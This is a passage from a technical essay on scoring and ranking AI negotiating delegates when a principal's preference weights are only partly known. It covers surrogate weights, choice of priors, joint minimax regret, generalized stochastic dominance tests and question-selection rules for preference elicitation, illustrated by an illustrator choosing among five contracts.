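The design also helps the centroid. The true weights come from a uniform distribution whose mean is the centroid, so on problems with known scores no other rule can have a lower expected loss. Danielson and Ekenberg (2016), in *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM*, tried two ways of drawing the weights. The first imitates a person who divides 100 points among the issues, and produces the usual uniform distribution. The second imitates a person who rates each issue separately, and then rescales the ratings to add up to 1. With 12 issues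 and 12 options, the centroid's hit rate was 83.4% with the first method and 73.4% with the second, while the hit rate of sum-reciprocal weights rose slightly, from 80.2% to 81.7%.

*A note on using centroid weights in additive multi-criteria decision analysis* also concludes that which formula performs best depends entirely on how the simulation defines the set of weights. People's actual weights then have to be found empirically. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compared eight formulas with a large sample of weights elicited from real people. Sum-reciprocal weights were closest on average, and centroid weights did relatively poorly. That seems a good reason to stop using the centroid by default, at least when the evaluator knows only a ranking.

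### A uniform prior is still a choice

The same ranking can give different results depending on whether the prior is uniform over weights or over ratings. The usual defence of a uniform prior over weights is that a ranking gives no reason to think one weighting more likely than another. Suppose instead that the illustrator rated each issue separately, and every set of ratings in her order was equally likely. Rescaling the ratings into weights puts more of the probability near equal weights. A would then be best with probability 16/91, or 18%, instead of 42%. Expected utility would be 72.3 for B, 63.7 for C and 61.4 for A, so C would overtake A.

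The shares also depend on the endpoints of the issue scales. The five contracts' fee scores run from 40 to 90, and an evaluator might stretch them to run from 0 to 100. The original range is half as wide as the new one, so the fee's weight halves relative to the others. If the evaluator translates the illustrator's statements correctly and then draws uniformly from the translated set, A is best in 16/29 of it, or 55%. A now beats B on first-place share, even though the contracts and the illustrator are the same. Tervonen warns against setting scales from the available options for a related reason, since adding one option could change all the shares.

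Splitting an issue into several criteria has a similar effect. Tervonen describes a choice between ten elevator systems for an office building, using six criteria, four of which measured how long passengers waited or travelled. With a uniform prior and no other information, those four would together get two-thirds of the weight on average, simply because service to passengers was split into four criteria. Partly to correct for this, the analysts required cost and floor space to carry at least 10% of the weight each.

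More draws can't fix any of this. After a million draws, the illustrator's 42% would be accurate to a tenth of a percentage point, and so would the 18% and the 55%.

### Priors learned from other principals

A company with many customers could replace the uniform prior with one based on what earlier principals turned out to want. This answers the complaint that the prior is arbitrary. The new prior is also the natural one for judging a product that will serve many similar people, if the earlier principals resemble the future ones and everyone's weights refer to the same issue scales.

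Scoring by expected utility can be unfair to an unusual principal and to a delegate that serves her well. Suppose four in five of the illustrators who gave the same ranking have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rest have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Under this prior, B's expected utility is 71.2 and A's is 62.4. One delegate signs B for everybody. Another finds out which kind of illustrator it is working for and signs A for the minority.

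| Delegate | Average score under the learned prior | Average utility the illustrators really get |
|---|---|---|
| Signs B for everybody | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| Signs B for most, A for the minority | 69.4 | 72.8 |

The score ranks the delegates in the wrong order because it penalises the second delegate for knowing something about its principals that the evaluator doesn't. A uniform prior can cause the same error, but a learned prior may be harder to dispute because it comes from data.

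The remedy is to give the evaluator the missing knowledge. If the delegate learned from an illustrator's emails that she needs the money, it should record this as a preference statement for her to confirm, and the evaluator should then use only the earlier principals who fit that statement. A learned prior is fair to an unusual principal when her statements capture what is unusual about her and enough earlier principals shared it. If only a handful did, it is better for the evaluator to report maximum regret for her or ask her directly. A principal should also be able to see the assumed weights and reject them.

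### Fixing the rule in advance

Each of the three undominated contracts ranks first under some published rule. C has the lowest maximum regret, and B has the lowest expected loss under a uniform prior. A ranks first under the central-value rule, which picks the contract with the highest midpoint between its lowest and highest possible utility: 70 for A, 65 for B and 64.5 for C. The developer of a delegate that signed A could cite Salo and Hämäläinen, who report simulations where rules based on central values tended to lose the least value, though they note that the result depends on assumptions such as uncorrelated options.

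Salo and Hämäläinen also warn that people in a group may argue for whichever rule supports their favourite option, and they advise agreeing on the rules beforehand. Developers who want their delegates to look good have the same incentive. A change of prior, fee scale or list of contracts can also put A ahead of B or behind C, so agreeing on the rule isn't enough when scoring delegates. Before the negotiations begin, the evaluator should also fix the prior and the ends of the scales and, if the score uses shares, decide how to treat near-identical deals.

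A sensible evaluator would choose two priors in advance instead of one, and rank two deals only where both give the same order. B has a lower expected loss than A and C under both uniform priors above (dividing points and rating issues separately). The order of A and C differs between the two priors, so the evaluator would leave them unranked.

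## From scoring deals to comparing delegates

A person choosing between two delegates wants to know which will serve her better over many negotiations, so an evaluator has to combine the scores of individual deals. If each deal is scored by maximum regret, adding up the scores can rank the two delegates in the wrong order.

### One principal, one unknown function

Suppose the illustrator's delegate negotiates with two publishers, each offering the same five contracts, and her utilities from the two contracts add up. Nobody knows her weighting, but it is the same one in both negotiations. She can't care only about the fee in one and equally about all three issues in the other. The evaluator should therefore add up the losses first and look for the worst weighting afterwards. If the delegate signs deal $x_k$ in negotiation $k$, where the feasible deals are $F_k$, its joint maximum regret is

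$$JMR = \max_{w \in W} \sum_k r_k(w), \qquad r_k(w) = \max_{y \in F_k} u_w(y) - u_w(x_k).$$

This number is never larger than the sum of the separate maximum regrets. At any weighting $w$, each loss $r_k(w)$ is at most its own maximum, so

$$\sum_k r_k(w) \;\le\; \sum_k \max_{v \in W} r_k(v).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $w$, so the inequality also holds at the weighting where the left-hand side is largest. The two sides are equal there only if the same weighting is worst for every deal.

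The table shows the total loss for four possible records at each of the illustrator's corners, which are again enough to find the maximum.

| Contracts signed | Fee only | Fee and schedule equally | All three equally | Joint maximum regret | Sum of separate maxima |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40 | 15 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| C and C | 46 | 22 | 36 | 46 | 46 |
| A and A | 0 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
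| B and B | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

A and B have separate maxima of 30 and 40, but the weighting that is worst for A makes B the best choice, so their joint maximum is only 40. Signing C twice has a joint maximum of 46. It is also worse than signing A and B under every admissible weighting, by 6, 7 and 6 points at the three corners. This is because C scores 67 on the fee, 61 on the schedule and 58 on the rights, while A and B average 70, 65 and 60. Since C is lower on every issue, signing it twice would be worse even if the illustrator had said nothing about her weights.

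An evaluator who scores each deal separately cannot see this. The dominance check returns "no verdict" for A, for B and for C both times. The sum of separate maxima does worse, since it favours C and C by 46 to 70. Both checks should therefore cover a principal's whole record, and single-deal scores should be kept for finding where a loss came from.

Repetition also weakens the defence of C as a cautious choice. Levi replied to Walley that mixtures of options are rarely available, but a delegate with several similar negotiations can mix A and B without flipping a coin, by signing A in some and B in others. Over seven negotiations, signing A four times and B three times has a joint maximum regret of 120 points, or 17.1 per negotiation, the same as for the lottery between A and B described earlier. Signing C every time has a joint maximum regret of 161.

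The delegate may not know that a second negotiation is coming, though. Once it has signed C, signing C again gives the lowest joint maximum regret, at 46 points against 48 for A and 63 for B. A delegate that minimises maximum regret at every step can therefore end up with a dominated record. Signing C first may have been reasonable if the delegate had no reason to expect another publisher, so the evaluator should record what it knew about future work.

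All this assumes that the utility of a pair of contracts is the sum of their separate utilities. If the illustrator instead judged a pair by its worse contract, C and C would be better at all three corners, but A and B would be better at the weights where A and B tie, because C is 3 points behind both of them there. The comparison would then be undecided, and an evaluator who checked only the corners would wrongly conclude that C and C was better.

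### Comparing two records directly

When two delegates face the same negotiations, the evaluator can compare them without listing the feasible deals. If one signs $x_k$ and the other signs $y_k$, the best feasible deal cancels out of the difference between their losses. What remains is the first delegate's total lead:

$$L(w) = \sum_k \big[u_w(x_k) - u_w(y_k)\big].$$

The dominance check for single deals also works on this total. It takes no more linear programs than it does for a single deal, however many negotiations there were, because only the total score on each issue matters. Doubts about whether a publisher would have agreed to A affect each delegate's regret but not the comparison between delegates.

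However, it is hard to ensure that both delegates face the same negotiations. An evaluator can restart a simulated publisher for the second delegate, but a real publisher will remember the first. To score a negotiation that ends without a deal, the evaluator also has to ask the principal what walking away is worth to her.

### Several principals

Now suppose the two contracts are for two illustrators who gave the same ranking of the issues. Their weights may differ, and nothing connects one person's weighting to the other's. The worst case can therefore combine the worst weighting for each of them. If $R_j(w_j)$ is the total loss over all of principal $j$'s negotiations, then

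$$\max_{w_1 \in W_1, \dots, w_m \in W_m} \sum_j R_j(w_j) = \sum_j \max_{w_j \in W_j} R_j(w_j).$$

Signing A and B dominated signing C twice when both deals were for one illustrator, but neither choice dominates when the deals are for two different illustrators. Signing A for one and B for the other could be 41 points better in total than signing C for both, or 29 points worse. Its total maximum regret is 70, compared with 46 for signing C for both. An evaluator who pools all the deals and averages the issue scores would miss this difference, because pooling treats the two illustrators as one person.

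These totals also assume that a point is worth the same to both principals, but nobody has asked them whether it is. It may be safer to count how many principals one delegate is proven better for, how many it is proven worse for, and how many neither is proven for. Counting doesn't require comparing the value of a point between people, although it ignores how much each of them gains or loses.

### Random outcomes and partly measured issues

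A delegate built on a language model may sign different contracts when it repeats the same negotiation. If the principal's utility function also describes her attitude to risk, the formulas above still hold with expected utilities in place of single results. But the formulas require a number for every issue, which the evaluator may not have. For example, the evaluator may know only that a shared copyright is better for the illustrator than none and worse than a full one.

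*Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) develops a method for preferences that are partly ordinal (only the order is known) and partly cardinal (the sizes of differences are known too). It describes a person's preferences with two lists. The first contains pairs of outcomes where $a$ is at least as good as $b$. The second contains pairs of exchanges where exchanging $b$ for $a$ is worth at least as much as exchanging $d$ for $c$. A utility function is compatible with the person's preferences if it respects both lists.

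Under generalised stochastic dominance, one delegate is at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every compatible utility function. If the second list is empty, this criterion is essentially ordinary first-order stochastic dominance. If the lists determine the utility function up to its scale, the criterion becomes a comparison of expected utilities. Jansen and colleagues also allow for unknown probabilities, which would help an evaluator who doesn't know how often a delegate will meet each kind of publisher. The inequality then has to hold for every probability distribution that fits the evidence.

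Later work applied the method to classifiers, which are programs that sort data into categories. Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, compare them over many data sets and several quality criteria. For delegates, negotiations take the place of data sets and issues take the place of criteria. The evaluator lists every deal that appears in either record, and adds an imaginary worst deal and best deal. If the two delegates reach deal $\ell$ in shares $p_\ell$ and $q_\ell$ of their negotiations, the linear program is

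$$\min_{u} \; \sum_\ell u_\ell\,(p_\ell - q_\ell)$$

subject to

- $u_{\text{worst}} = 0$ and $u_{\text{best}} = 1$,
- $u_i \ge u_j$ whenever deal $i$ is at least as good as deal $j$,
- $u_i - u_j \ge u_k - u_l$ whenever going from $j$ to $i$ is at least as large an improvement as going from $l$ to $k$.

The delegate with shares $p_\ell$ is at least as good as the other exactly when the minimum is not negative. The unknowns are the utilities of whole deals, so the program doesn't assume a weighted sum. The evaluator can also add the principal's stated choices between deals as further inequalities. The number of constraints can grow with the fourth power of the number of different deals, so 100 deals could mean about 100 million constraints.

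Weaker assumptions also settle fewer comparisons. Suppose the evaluator trusts only the order of the scores within each issue. Each of A, B and C is worse than each of the others on at least one issue, so a compatible function could give C a value near 1 and both A and B values near 0. Signing A and B would then no longer dominate signing C twice. If instead the scores on all three issues are cardinal and the program covers every possible combination of scores, an improvement of a given size must be worth the same wherever it starts. Only weighted sums have this property, so signing A and B again dominates signing C twice.

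The method compares distributions of results, not results on matching cases. Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, give an example with four data sets, where each of two classifiers does better on two. When they pair one classifier's results with the other's in reverse order, one classifier is at least as good in every pair and strictly better in at least one, so it dominates. This argument is fair for one principal, whose utility function is the same throughout, but it fails for several principals, because a good deal for one person doesn't make up for a bad deal for another. An evaluator should therefore run the program separately for each principal.

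### Testing whether a lead is luck

A delegate can look dominant in a small sample by chance. The 2022 classifier paper tests for this with a permutation test, which works as follows for delegates with $s$ results each:

1. Solve the linear program for the two records and note the minimum.
2. Put all $2s$ results into one pool.
3. Split the pool into two groups of $s$, in every possible way or many times at random, and solve the program for each split.
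4. Sort the minimums from these splits.
5. Call the lead significant at the 5% level if the observed minimum is higher than 95% of them.

If the delegates were equally good in every respect, the real split of their records would look like any other. A significant result shows only that the two distributions differ in the direction of dominance. Jansen and colleagues would have preferred to test against the hypothesis of no dominance, but found the behaviour of the minimum under that hypothesis too hard to analyse.

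They also had to adjust the linear program. In the form above, its minimum is zero whenever there is dominance, so a narrow lead looks the same as a wide one. They therefore require each strict preference to be worth at least a small amount $\delta$.

In a comparison of eight classifiers on 16 data sets, they found no significant pairs without this threshold after correcting for the number of tests. With $\delta = 0.00001$, they report eleven significant pairs at an overall level of 5%. That count seems too high. Eight classifiers make 56 ordered pairs, so a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among all the tests, would require the observed minimum to exceed those from more than 99.91% of the splits. Only four of the eleven pairs meet that requirement. With 1,000 random splits, a single unfavourable split would make a pair fail, so an evaluator with eight delegates should draw many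 more splits.

### The front of undominated competitors

When some competitors can't be ranked against each other, the evaluator can report those that no other competitor strictly dominates. The 2024 paper calls this set the GSD-front, after generalised stochastic dominance. To show that a new classifier belongs to the set, Jansen and colleagues test it against every rival and accept it only if they can reject, for each rival, the hypothesis that the rival is at least as good. They recommend the method for checking whether a new classifier could improve on existing ones, not for choosing a single winner.

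One experiment compared seven classifiers on 80 data sets from the OpenML platform. It treated accuracy as cardinal, and training and prediction times as ordinal because they depend on the computer. The front in the sample consisted of random forests, decision trees and nearest neighbours, whereas all seven classifiers were undominated under ordinary issue-by-issue dominance on each data set. Support vector machines were outside the sample's front because decision trees dominated them, but they passed the test against four of the other six classifiers. They therefore significantly belong to the front of the smaller group containing them and those four.

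Another experiment compared a new rule-based classifier with five established ones on 62 data sets. It could not reject the hypothesis that the established classifier dominates the new one in any of the five comparisons, but this does not prove that any of them does.

The standard test assumes that the data sets are independent draws from the same population. To check how much the result depends on this assumption, Jansen and colleagues suppose that $k$ of the $s$ data sets could come from any distribution. A split then counts in favour of rejection only if its minimum exceeds the observed one by more than $2k/(s-k)$. The result for support vector machines held with up to seven such data sets out of 80. The same check would be useful for delegates, since test negotiations often share a template or a simulated counterparty.

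*Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to language models. For each of 50 prompts, it compared a human continuation with five from the model Qwen 2.5-7B, each produced by a different method of choosing the next word. It treated an automatic quality score as cardinal and ratings from two of the researchers, who did not know which texts were human, as ordinal. The human texts were significantly in the front at the 5% level, but only if at most one prompt broke the sampling assumption. This means that none of the five word-choice methods is at least as good as human writing under every compatible function, but not that human writing is better than any of them.

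*Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (2024) presents a related test, also for language models scored on several measures. The test uses a relaxed form of dominance that measures how badly one model violates the dominance condition, so it can still rank two models when the violation is small.

Reaching the front is also a modest achievement for a delegate, because one that always signs C could do it when compared with one that always signs A and another that always signs B.

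### Publishing an incomplete ranking

Leaderboards often sort competitors by average rank, so adding a competitor can reverse the order of two others even though their results have not changed. In an example from Jansen and colleagues, one classifier beats a second on three of five data sets and has the better average rank. Adding a third classifier puts the second ahead of the first. One delegate's lead over another, by contrast, does not depend on which other delegates are in the table.

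An evaluator could instead publish the lowest and highest lead for every pair of delegates. The table shows these leads, in points per negotiation, for four delegates that have each handled the same even number of negotiations for the illustrator. One alternates between A and B. Of the other three, one always signs A, one always signs B and one always signs C.

| Pair | Lowest lead | Highest lead | Verdict |
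|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating over always C | 3 | 3.5 | Alternating is better |
| Alternating over always A | −20 | 15 | Not ordered |
| Alternating over always B | −15 | 20 | Not ordered |
| Always C over always A | −23 | 12 | Not ordered |
| Always C over always B | −18 | 17 | Not ordered |
| Always A over always B | −30 | 40 | Not ordered |

Only one of the six pairs is ordered, but the other rows are still useful to a buyer. With the delegate that always signs C instead of the one that always signs A, the illustrator could lose at most 23 points per negotiation and gain at most 12. The evaluator should also report each delegate's joint maximum regret per negotiation, which is 20 for alternating, 23 for C, 30 for A and 40 for B. Readers may mistake these four numbers for a complete ranking, so the table of pairs should appear next to them. A diagram can also show the verdicts, with a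 line running down from each delegate to those it dominates and no line between unordered pairs.

The leads in the table come from fixed records, so their ranges reflect only the illustrator's unstated preferences, not sampling error. Suppose one delegate signs A or B at random with equal probability in each negotiation, and another always signs C. If only the fee counts, the first delegate's lead in a single negotiation is either 23 or −17 points, with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 20. If the measured average is 3 after 100 negotiations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 7. It would take about 170 negotiations for the interval to exclude zero, even though the first delegate's true average is better under every admissible weighting.

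With a weighted sum, the evaluator can test the lead at each corner and doesn't need the permutation test. If dominance is false, the true lead is negative in at least one corner, and a 5% test there will wrongly find a positive lead at most 5% of the time. The evaluator can test every corner at the 5% level and declare dominance only if every test finds a positive lead, with no further correction for that pair.

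A published table should give these confidence intervals separately for each corner, rather than combining them with the range across corners into one wide error bar. Readers can then see why a pair of delegates is not ordered. If the lead is clearly positive at one corner and clearly negative at another, running more negotiations won't order the pair, but getting another statement from the principal might. If an interval includes zero, more negotiations might be enough.

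## How much ranking power survives and how fast more statements restore it

How much another statement from the illustrator would help rank the delegates depends on the evaluator's question. One good question is enough to identify her best contract, but other questions may not identify it.

### Three measures of ranking power

An evaluator can measure ranking power by the fraction of pairs of feasible deals in which one deal dominates the other, by the size of the undominated set, or by minimax regret. Ties aside, if one deal dominates another, it still does after a new statement is added, and neither the size of the undominated set nor minimax regret increases.

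Each measure can mislead. The share of pairs ordered is inflated when the list includes a hopeless deal. The illustrator's ranking of the issues orders five of the ten pairs, but four of those five only place E below another contract, and without E the share falls to one in six. Near-copies enlarge the undominated set. Adding the slight variation on B that the publisher might also accept would raise it from three contracts to four, even though the choice between the two versions hardly matters. Minimax regret stays at 23 in both cases, but it needs a common scale and doesn't show how the deals below the top compare.

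### Random deals and efficient deals

Suppose the illustrator had said nothing about her weights, and the issue scores of two deals were independent random draws without ties. Deal $x$ would beat deal $y$ on any one issue with probability 1/2, and on all $d$ issues with probability $(1/2)^d$. Since $y$ is equally likely to beat $x$ on every issue, the chance that one of them dominates the other is

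$$2 \cdot \left(\tfrac12\right)^d = 2^{\,1-d}.$$

That is 25% for three issues and about 6% for five.

The undominated set grows with the number of issues too. To find its expected size $m_d(n)$ for $n$ random deals, sort the deals from best to worst on one issue. Only the $k-1$ deals above the $k$-th can dominate it. It survives if it is undominated among those $k$ deals on the other $d-1$ issues, which has probability $m_{d-1}(k)/k$. Adding up these chances gives

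$$m_d(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{m_{d-1}(k)}{k}, \qquad m_1(k) = 1.$$

Out of 100 random deals, about 14 are undominated with three issues and about 44 with five.

Knowing how the principal ranks the issues restores a surprising amount of the power to compare deals. Deal $x$ is at least as good as $y$ under every set of weights consistent with the ranking if its total lead on the top $j$ issues is not negative for any $j$ from 1 to $d$. If the leads on the separate issues are independent and follow the same distribution, these running totals form a random walk. The chance that one deal dominates the other is then $2\binom{2d}{d}/4^d$, by a theorem of Erik Sparre Andersen.

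| Issues | Pairs ordered with no statements | Pairs ordered after a full ranking of the issues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 25% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 6% | 49% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 35% |

Negotiated deals are harder to rank than random ones. A publisher that gives way on the fee wants something back on the schedule or the rights, and competent delegates keep pushing until it will give no more. Suppose each point on issue $i$ costs the publisher $c_i$, and it accepts any contract whose total cost stays within a limit. Two contracts $x$ and $y$ at that limit cost it the same, so

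$$\sum_i c_i\,(s_i(x) - s_i(y)) = 0.$$

The costs, rescaled to add up to 1, are a possible weighting under which $x$ and $y$ tie. The lead of $x$ over $y$ is linear in the weights, so if it is positive in one direction from this weighting, it is negative in the opposite direction. Neither contract can therefore dominate the other when the weighting lies in the interior of the admissible set. With no statements, every set of positive costs lies in the interior, so an evaluator can order 0% of efficient contracts instead of 25%.

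Whether the ranking helps then depends on the publisher's costs. If every point costs it the same, the tie is at equal weights, which is a corner of the triangle of weights her ranking allows, and some pairs can be ordered again. If its costs are in the proportions 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the tie is still inside that triangle, and the ranking orders no pair at the limit. This matters little if her real weights are close to the publisher's costs, because all these contracts are then worth nearly the same to her. If her weights are far from those costs, a statement that rules out the tie can order some of the pairs.

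### One answer away from a winner

The five contracts on the illustrator's list are not all efficient, so an evaluator can order a few of them from the start.

| What she has said | Pairs ordered, out of 10 | Undominated contracts | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | A, B, C, D | 39 |
| The ranking of the issues | 5 | A, B, C | 23 |
| The ranking, and which of A and B she prefers | 8 | The one she names | 0 |

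As the dominance checks showed, her ranking also establishes that C beats D and A beats E. It lowers minimax regret too, because it rules out the possibility that she cares only about the schedule. With no statements, C could fall 39 points behind B in that case, and every other contract could fall further behind the best one under some weighting.

The last step works whichever contract she names, because the best contract is either A or B at every admissible weighting. Her answer would have determined the best contract even if she had never ranked the issues, since some mixture of A and B beats each of the other contracts on every issue. Without that ranking, though, her answer would have ordered only six or seven pairs.

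Finding the full ranking takes longer. Five contracts can be put in 120 orders, and her ranking of the issues leaves six of them. Starting from the corner where only the fee counts, they are ACDBE, ACBDE, ABCDE, BACDE, BCADE and BCDAE. Each differs from the next by one swap. Her answer to "A or B?" leaves three. If she names A, the evaluator still doesn't know where B stands relative to C and D, and if she names B, the same is true of A. The evaluator can then find the right order with one or two more questions.

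An evaluator who only has to judge whether a delegate signed the best contract can stop asking questions after the principal's first answer, which names her favourite. If she names B and the two delegates signed C and A, the evaluator can fault both but may need another answer to tell which did worse.

### When the value curves are unknown too

Her answer orders six pairs because her issue scores are not in dispute. Suppose instead that the evaluator knows only that more is never worse on any issue, and allows any value curve that fits. If she has not ranked the issues and says she prefers B to A, C could still be her favourite. For example, schedule scores above 61 and rights scores above 58 might be worth nothing extra to her, in which case B would have no advantage over C, which pays better. Under this weaker assumption, her answer would order only four pairs and leave B, C and D all undominated.

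Spliet and Tervonen (2014) studied this kind of model in *Preference inference with general additive value models and holistic pair-wise statements*. They worked out conditions under which stated preferences between whole options imply further preferences, and in their computational experiments these conditions were enough to find every such inference. They concluded that general additive models are unlikely to be useful by themselves when people only compare whole options.

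Flexible curves still have an advantage, though, because a rigid model may fit no one. In *Expressiveness and robustness measures for the evaluation of an additive value function*, Kadziński, Ghaderi and colleagues (2017) used simulations to study both expressiveness and robustness. They measured expressiveness by how often at least one value function fitted a person's comparisons, and by how clearly it could separate the options compared. They measured robustness by how many pairs every fitting function ordered the same way, and by how many of those orderings went beyond what the person had said. They varied the number of options, criteria and comparisons, the distribution of scores, and the method for choosing the points where the curves may bend. Greater expressiveness came with less robustness, so they recommend a compromise.

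A sensible compromise is for the delegate's evaluator to settle the curve for each issue with a few direct questions before asking about whole deals. Asking the illustrator whether a schedule score above 61 is worth anything to her is much easier than inferring the answer from comparisons of contracts.

### Choosing the next question

The table shows what the evaluator would learn from three possible questions once the issues are ranked. The third column gives the share of the illustrator's triangle that is consistent with each answer.

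| Question | Answer | Share of the triangle | Pairs ordered | Undominated | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | A | 42% | 8 | A | 0 |
| A or B? | B | 58% | 8 | B | 0 |
| A or C? | A | 56% | 7 | A, B | 6.9 |
| A or C? | C | 44% | 9 | B | 0 |
| B or C? | B | 71% | 7 | A, B | 6.6 |
| B or C? | C | 29% | 9 | A | 0 |

If the evaluator asks about A and C and hears "A", C is ruled out, but either A or B could still be best. Hearing "C" would have shown that B is best, since B beats both of the others wherever C beats A. A program that chooses questions has to consider what each possible answer would rule out before it knows which one it will get.

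Ciomek, Kadziński and Tervonen (2017), in *Heuristics for selecting pair-wise elicitation questions in multiple criteria choice problems*, designed rules for finding the single best option in as few questions as possible. Each rule selects the next comparison that most reduces uncertainty about the winner, based only on the possible answers to that question. This uncertainty can be measured by the number of potentially optimal options or by the entropy of the first-place shares, which is highest when several options are equally likely to win and zero when the winner is certain. For the illustrator, the entropy is 0.98 bits before the next question. Asking "A or B?" always reduces it to zero, while asking "A or C?" leaves an average of 0.46 bits. The rules helped most when there were many options and few criteria, and when the value curves had few bends.

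Choosing questions to produce a full ranking requires other rules. A companion paper, *Heuristics for prioritizing pair-wise elicitation questions with additive multi-attribute value models* (Ciomek, Kadziński and Tervonen, 2017), tests rules that choose questions by their effect on the necessary preferences, the best and worst rank each option can reach, or the shares of the set that favour each option. Some of these rules did well in many kinds of simulated problem, and an experiment in which 101 people ranked ten mobile phone packages on four criteria confirmed which rules did well.

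Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, aimed at minimax regret instead. Their questions ask whether the user would rather have a certain outcome or a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability $l$ and the worst outcome otherwise. On a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1, "the certain outcome" means that its utility is above $l$. They compared three rules for choosing the outcome and the value of $l$:

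1. Pick the question with the largest guaranteed reduction in minimax regret, assuming the less helpful answer.
2. Pick the question with the largest average reduction over the two answers, counting both equally.
3. Pick the question with the largest expected reduction, weighting each answer by its probability.

The cautious rule did worst. Often every question has one answer that brings no immediate improvement, and the rule then assigns no value to any of them. In a simulated auction with 27 possible bids and eight outcomes, it stalled within five questions in all 40 trials, with minimax regret still at 0.8 on average. The averaging rule stalled because it could keep picking the same question, one whose helpful answer was impossible, without gaining any information. Its minimax regret was 0.18 after 40 questions.

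The expected-reduction rule avoids both problems. It brought average minimax regret below 0.1 within 20 questions and to about 0.04 after 40. The user's actual loss fell faster, to under 0.1 after five questions and almost zero after 20. A delegate that asks five good questions may therefore already be making good choices, though an evaluator who relies only on the minimax regret guarantee cannot yet confirm it.

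This rule needs a probability for each answer, and Wang and Boutilier used a uniform prior. They did not use the prior to judge the decisions, so a bad prior may waste questions but cannot invalidate the guarantee. In a flight-booking problem with 20 flights, where users' tastes clustered around a typical profile, a rough prior reflecting this clustering brought the actual loss to zero within four questions in every trial.

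### Questions for very large problems

In *Regret-based Utility Elicitation in Constraint-based Decision Problems*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues tested rules for choosing questions on the house-buying and car-rental problems whose computing times came up earlier. Each question asks whether one utility parameter, such as the value of a certain engine in a certain class of car, is above or below a given number.

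The simplest rule finds the parameter with the widest gap between its bounds and asks about the midpoint. It comes with a proof. If there are $n$ parameters and the initial gaps allow a regret of at most $m$, then minimax regret is at most $\varepsilon$ after

$$n \log_2 (m/\varepsilon)$$

questions. With ten parameters, dividing the bound by 16 takes 40 questions, because each gap has to be halved four times. No rule can do better in the worst case.

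In practice it did poorly, because many of its questions were about combinations that no available product has. A rule without such a proof worked much better. It takes the deal with the lowest maximum regret and the rival that makes this deal look worst, and selects the most uncertain parameter in either of them for the next question. For the car rentals, this rule reduced minimax regret from 18% of the best achievable utility to under 2% after 80 questions, and to almost zero after 160. For the houses, regret fell from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions. Each figure is an average over 45 simulated users.

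The researchers admit that even 80 questions are far more than most people would answer about a rental car. They chose huge problems to test the computation, and they think 160 questions are reasonable when the stakes are high. A contract with three issues and known scores is a much smaller task.

Limiting the rule's computing time to five seconds per question did not make the questions less effective. A simpler rule that needs only 0.1 seconds did nearly as well. Under this rule, each question is about the most uncertain parameter in either the deal with the highest possible utility or the deal with the highest guaranteed utility.

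### How few questions could be enough

A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of possibilities. Sorting $n$ deals with no assumptions about the person's preferences therefore takes roughly $n \log_2 n$ comparisons. Assuming a form for the utility function rules out most orders in advance, as in the illustrator's case, where six remained.

Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, work out how much this saves. They place each object at a known point in $d$-dimensional space and assume that the person ranks the objects by distance from an unknown ideal point. Ranking by a weighted sum is a special case. Each comparison shows which side of a flat boundary the ideal point is on, and the boundaries cut the space into cells, one for each possible ranking. For $n$ objects there are about $n^{2d}$ cells, compared with $n!$ rankings without the distance assumption,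 so about $2d \log_2 n$ answers could in principle be enough to find the person's ranking.

Their algorithm comes close to the theoretical minimum. It takes the objects in random order and fits each new one into the ranking so far, asking about a pair only if the earlier answers don't already imply the result. As the cell around the ideal point shrinks, few new boundaries cross it, so the number of questions stays within a constant multiple of $d \log n$ on average. In simulations with 100 objects and between 1 and 100 dimensions, it never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum.

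Choosing the pairs at random, or fixing them all beforehand, loses almost all of this advantage. To determine a ranking, the evaluator needs the answer for every boundary of that ranking's cell, and a random draw is likely to miss one. For 100 objects in three dimensions, Jamieson and Nowak's formulas give a theoretical minimum of about 35 questions. With random pairs, the evaluator needs to ask about 3,900 of the 4,950 possible pairs to have a 50% chance of determining the ranking.

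The effect appears even with the illustrator's five contracts. Suppose her true order is BACDE. Without the answer to "A or B?", ABCDE would also fit, and without the answer to "A or C?", so would BCADE. An evaluator who asks about the ten pairs in random order needs 7.3 questions on average to reach both of these, while one who starts with "A or B?" and then asks "A or C?" needs two.

These savings depend on the form assumed for the utility function. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) proves that if utility can be any function that never falls as an objective improves, even finding the best outcome for two people can take a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. If utility is a weighted sum, the minimum number of comparisons needed to learn the weights to within $\varepsilon$ grows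 only like $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$.

### From one list of deals to the next

After the illustrator answers "B", minimax regret is zero, but the evaluator still knows little about her weights, because the admissible set still covers 58% of the triangle. Suppose a second publisher offers her a choice between a contract scoring 60, 80 and 20 on fee, schedule and rights and another scoring 40, 80 and 80. Depending on which of the remaining weightings is hers, the first could be up to 12.7 points better for her, or the second up to 13.3 points better. Minimax regret on this list is therefore 12.7, although nothing about her has changed.

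This is why the transplant researchers warn against carrying a regret bound over to a new feasible set. Their own feasible set was going to change, because the outcomes an allocation policy can achieve depend on donor supply and medical practice. So they set out to learn the actual weights.

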